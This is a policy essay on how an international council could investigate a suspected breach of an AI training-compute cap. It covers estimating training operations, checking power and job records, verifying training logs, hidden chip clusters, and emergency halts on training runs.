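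When the council turns to clarification, it should ask B how many parameters (adjustable values) the model has and how many tokens (fragments of text) B trained it on. Asking whether B broke the treaty invites a denial. Training an ordinary language model takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 20 billion parameters needs about 7.8 × 10²³ operations if trained on 6.5 trillion tokens and about 1.3 × 10²⁴ if trained on 10.8 trillion. The argument is then about the amount of training data, for which the developer has records.

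The council should also ask which number format the chips used. A assumed 16-bit arithmetic, but an H100 can perform about twice as many operations a second in 8-bit. Scher and colleagues would count those operations in full, so 30 per cent utilisation in 8-bit would put the run at about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations. B should also say whether it started from scratch or from an existing model, and whether the chips did anything besides training, since answering customers' questions with a finished model would not count towards the cap.

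B can refuse any of this on the grounds that the model's size and training data are trade secrets. It could offer only the total number of operations, which would reveal much less, but then nobody could check that number.

### Checking the answer

Suppose B replies that the total was 7.8 × 10²³ operations. The council can ask experts whether that total accounts for the time the chips were available, a method that Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. The cluster had 720,000 chip-hours available. At 50 per cent utilisation, the declared operations would have taken 432,000 of them, leaving 288,000 unexplained. In one version of the method, the experts assume a high utilisation so that a government cannot explain the missing hours just by claiming its software was slow. B would have to show that its software was slow or that the chips were doing something else.

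The training records could show which. Developers save snapshots of a model as they train it. Experts could pick pairs of consecutive snapshots at random, repeat the training between them and check whether they get the same result. If they used the same kind of chips, they could also time the work and estimate chip utilisation. B might still have padded its code with useless operations to fill the time, which Baker and colleagues consider one of the harder tricks to counter. Their methods are also meant for thousands of chips running for months, so in a case this small the margin of error could be larger than the disputed amount.

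*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 tools by how ready they are. The table mostly follows those ratings and applies them to B's cluster.

| Evidence | What it could show | Whether it exists today | How to protect B's secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power records | Whether the chips were busy or switched off | Yes, but it gives only a rough idea of the number of operations | Hand over hourly totals only |
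| Billing and job records | Who used the chips, and for how long | Yes, but the operator keeps them | Remove other customers' names |
| Operation counters on the chips | How many operations the chips performed | H100s have counters meant for debugging; tamper-resistant ones need years of work | Release totals only |
| Training logs and snapshots | The model's size, its training data and its starting point | Developers have them; confidential ways of checking them are still experimental | Repeat samples in a data centre that both sides trust |
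| Staff interviews | Whether the records leave anything out | Yes, though staff may lie or fear punishment | Agree on the topics beforehand |
| On-site inspection | The number and type of chips | Yes | Let inspectors take no data or storage devices away |

The tools that would help most are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that secure on-chip meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Even the European Union's AI Act, which sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for its stricter duties, relies on figures that developers report themselves. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspections as established and video inspections as relatively established, but audits of the computing power that cloud companies supply to customers as novel. Cloud companies already keep the records, but governments have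 little experience of checking them in another country.

For B's cluster, then, the council could realistically ask for power records, job records, interviews and a visit. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that physical access can often make up for missing technology. This is encouraging if B is willing to admit inspectors, but B would have to let foreigners closer to its secrets than it would with better tools.

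Repeating parts of the training would reveal the most, but it would be the hardest check to get B to accept. Scher and Thiergart call a data centre that both sides trust "a tall order". *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way to repeat sampled blocks of fine-tuning inside a protected computing environment, on standard hardware, while allowing for small rounding differences. It is meant for customers checking a commercial provider, which is much easier than checking a hostile government.

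Some protections have to be in place before a dispute starts. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a device that would sit on the cables into a data centre and compute a hash of everything that passes. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if the data changes but does not reveal the contents. The inspecting side would receive only the hashes, and could later ask for the matching data to be sent to a secure facility for checking. If one record in 1,000 were false, 3,200 random checks would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. Nobody has built the device yet, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

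Interviews need to protect the staff as well as B. Baker and colleagues suggest a room where an employee uses a computer to read what the developer has declared about the employee's work. Representatives of both sides supervise, but neither can see the screen. This keeps B's declarations private and lets the employee report a false one without B's representative knowing.

### From facts to a deal

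The council can recommend an interpretation of the counting rule, a remedy, or both. B may reject the advice. If the experts report a range, such as 7.5 to 8.2 × 10²³, other governments can compare it with the cap themselves.

To broker a deal, the council has to address B's fear of spying and A's fear of being cheated. It could propose that A open one of its own clusters to the same checks. B would then concede no more than its accuser, and A would have to decide how much it wanted the answer. Either side could refuse.

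If the talks fail, the council can refer the dispute along with a file that separates the agreed facts from the contested ones. Even if B refuses to accept a court's jurisdiction, it cannot take back the answers it has already given.

### Two honest counts

In one possible ending, B opens its logs and they confirm 20 billion parameters and 6.5 trillion tokens. A's engineers use the same logs to calculate a total of 1.04 × 10²⁴ operations, which is just over the cap. Neither side has made a mistake, but B counted only the operations that the training required, while A counted everything the chips did. To save memory, B's developer discarded intermediate results and recomputed them when needed, which can add about two operations to the usual six per parameter per token. The chips were 40 per cent busy, so A's source was somewhat off.

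Scher and colleagues define the measure by the number of operations "done", which seems to support A, but their definition does not mention repeated operations. Although including repeats makes it easier to compare a declaration with the hardware's records, counting each operation once is a better guide to how capable the model is likely to be, and does not penalise a developer for repeating operations to save memory.

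The council can do almost everything needed to settle this dispute. It can recommend one rule for all parties, and B will find it easier to agree if the rule applies only to runs that start after its adoption. Without a council, A might have relied on its own count and treated B as a cheat.

### A company over the limit

Suppose instead that the records show 10.8 trillion tokens. A private developer had planned a legal run, saw that the model was still improving and kept training until the run was about 30 per cent over the cap. B's government knew nothing about this until it received the council's question.

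The developer is not a party to the treaty, so the council has to go through B. Unless B has a law that lets it demand the company's logs, it may be unable to answer within five days even if it wants to. A company that rents chips can also divide its work among several cloud providers, so that each sees only part of it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that developers notify their government before large runs, that data centres file usage reports and accept audits, and that companies that refuse oversight be barred from accumulating large numbers of advanced chips. A treaty that required such laws would give B the means to get the answer and to punish the company.

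The council gives B a reason to investigate and a private setting in which to admit what it finds. It can also recommend a remedy and send someone to confirm that B has carried it out. Stopping an unfinished run is simple, but here the model already exists. The developer could delete it in front of inspectors, but they could not be certain that no copy remained. The council might more practically recommend keeping the model in a monitored data centre, with no release or further training for a fixed period. That period has to be long enough to cancel the advantage gained by exceeding the limit, or other companies will learn that they can benefit from doing the same.

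### A secret programme

The hardest case is when B's government is lying. Its records for the 1,000 chips add up to 7.8 × 10²³ and pass every check, but the government is also running 10,000 chips that it never registered.

Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can entirely rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the larger ones would be hard to conceal. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest but would leave perhaps a million unaccounted for. B needs only 1 per cent of that million, or about 10,000 chips.

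The known cluster might still reveal the programme. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a developer could do forbidden research on secret chips and then use larger, monitored clusters for the heavy training. If B's first snapshot can already write fluent text, the run did not start from scratch, and the council can ask where the earlier training took place. It can also ask chip-making countries for their sales records without B's permission. A hidden site also needs builders, suppliers and maintenance staff, any of whom might disclose it.

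None of these steps will stop a government that is determined to break the treaty. The council helps mainly by getting B to make specific statements, such as a list of all its clusters, that a defector or a sales record could later contradict. If that happened, other governments would have better grounds for sanctions or export controls than A's anonymous source. If B refuses to answer at all, they will have only its silence to go on, and B can say that it is protecting military secrets.

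### When training is faster than diplomacy

With 1,000 chips at 40 per cent utilisation, a run takes about 29 days to reach the cap, so a complaint in the first week leaves plenty of time for a reply. With 10,000 of the same chips, it takes about 2.9 days. If A complains at the start and B takes the full five days to answer, the run will have passed 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations by then. The institute's draft allows 36 hours just to acknowledge a complaint, and the cluster could get halfway to the cap in that time. With 100,000 chips, the run would reach the cap in about seven hours.

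Shorter deadlines would not solve this, because no government can prepare a reliable answer in seven hours. At 40 per cent utilisation, any cluster of more than about 5,800 such chips can reach the cap within five days. A treaty could require advance notice of every training run on clusters above that size, including the planned model size and number of tokens. The governments could then argue about counting rules before training started.

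If the run is already under way, they could agree to pause it. A developer can save a snapshot, stop and resume later with little lost work. At $2 per chip-hour, the price Baker and colleagues assume for an H100, five idle days on 10,000 chips would cost $2.4 million. That is a serious sum for a start-up, but not for a company training frontier models. A pause is also easy to check, since it is much easier to tell from power records whether a cluster is off than what it is computing.

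A milder measure would limit the speed of the connections between chips. Chips usually exchange far more data when training a model than when running a finished one, so a cluster with slow connections could keep serving customers but could not train efficiently. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology. But the limit is becoming less dependable. Ansari notes that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. The limit would probably still be enough for a few days.

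B should also preserve the evidence. Within a day of a complaint, it could send hashes of its logs and latest snapshot to the council. This would keep B from rewriting the logs undetected while it prepared its reply, though it would not show that they were accurate in the first place.

A council without binding authority cannot order a halt, but the parties can agree in the treaty that a halt begins automatically when the council receives a sufficiently detailed complaint. Scher and colleagues let the head of their technical body change the training limits immediately if delay would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. An emergency halt could work similarly, with a limit of five days.

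An automatic halt would tempt governments to complain whenever a rival was about to finish an important model. The treaty could allow only one halt per run and make the accuser pay for the idle time if the experts' count was below the cap. Poorer countries would then need help with the cost, or only rich ones would risk complaining.

### Five rules that need no power to judge

Any party should be able to call a meeting by filing a complaint, as under the Biological Weapons Convention. The usual worry is that governments will use complaints as propaganda, but under an AI treaty a complaint also gives a guilty government warning to start hiding evidence. The duty to preserve records helps with the known cluster, but not with a secret one. A may therefore prefer to watch quietly for a while, and the treaty should not penalize it for waiting.

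The accused should have no veto over questions, experts' reports or advice. The Montreal Protocol's parties gave Russia no such veto. Washington and Beijing are the most likely to object, because both would expect other governments to use the rule against them. They might accept the rule if it covered only advice and left them in control of access to their data centres. Leaving them that control would be a weakness, but the council could at least say that it had asked for access and been refused.

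A standing panel of technical experts would save the weeks it takes to choose people during a dispute. Neutral experts will be hard to find. An academic whom Baker and colleagues interviewed put the number of hardware security researchers in the United States at 100 to 200, including graduate students. Many people who know how to train large models have worked for the companies they would be checking. Governments may also suspect the panel of spying. Each government could strike a few names from the list when it joins the treaty, but not after someone has accused it. Critics could fairly add that the panel's count would in effect be a verdict, which is unavoidable with a numerical cap because the count would show whether the run exceeded it.

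Deadlines should apply to the council as well as the accused, and the next step should begin automatically when a deadline passes. For instance, if the members have not agreed on a list of questions within two days, the panel could send its own. Tight deadlines produce careless or evasive answers, particularly when a private company holds the logs, so it would be more realistic to ask the accused to preserve records within a day, provide basic numbers within five days and give access to the logs within about two weeks.

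If B does not reply, the council should publish the question and the fact that B did not answer. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty can make a refusal to cooperate a breach in its own right. The council's staff could record such a breach by checking that the deadline had passed, without judging the training run. Publication might reveal a military site or harden B's position, so the council should warn B privately first and leave the location out of the notice.
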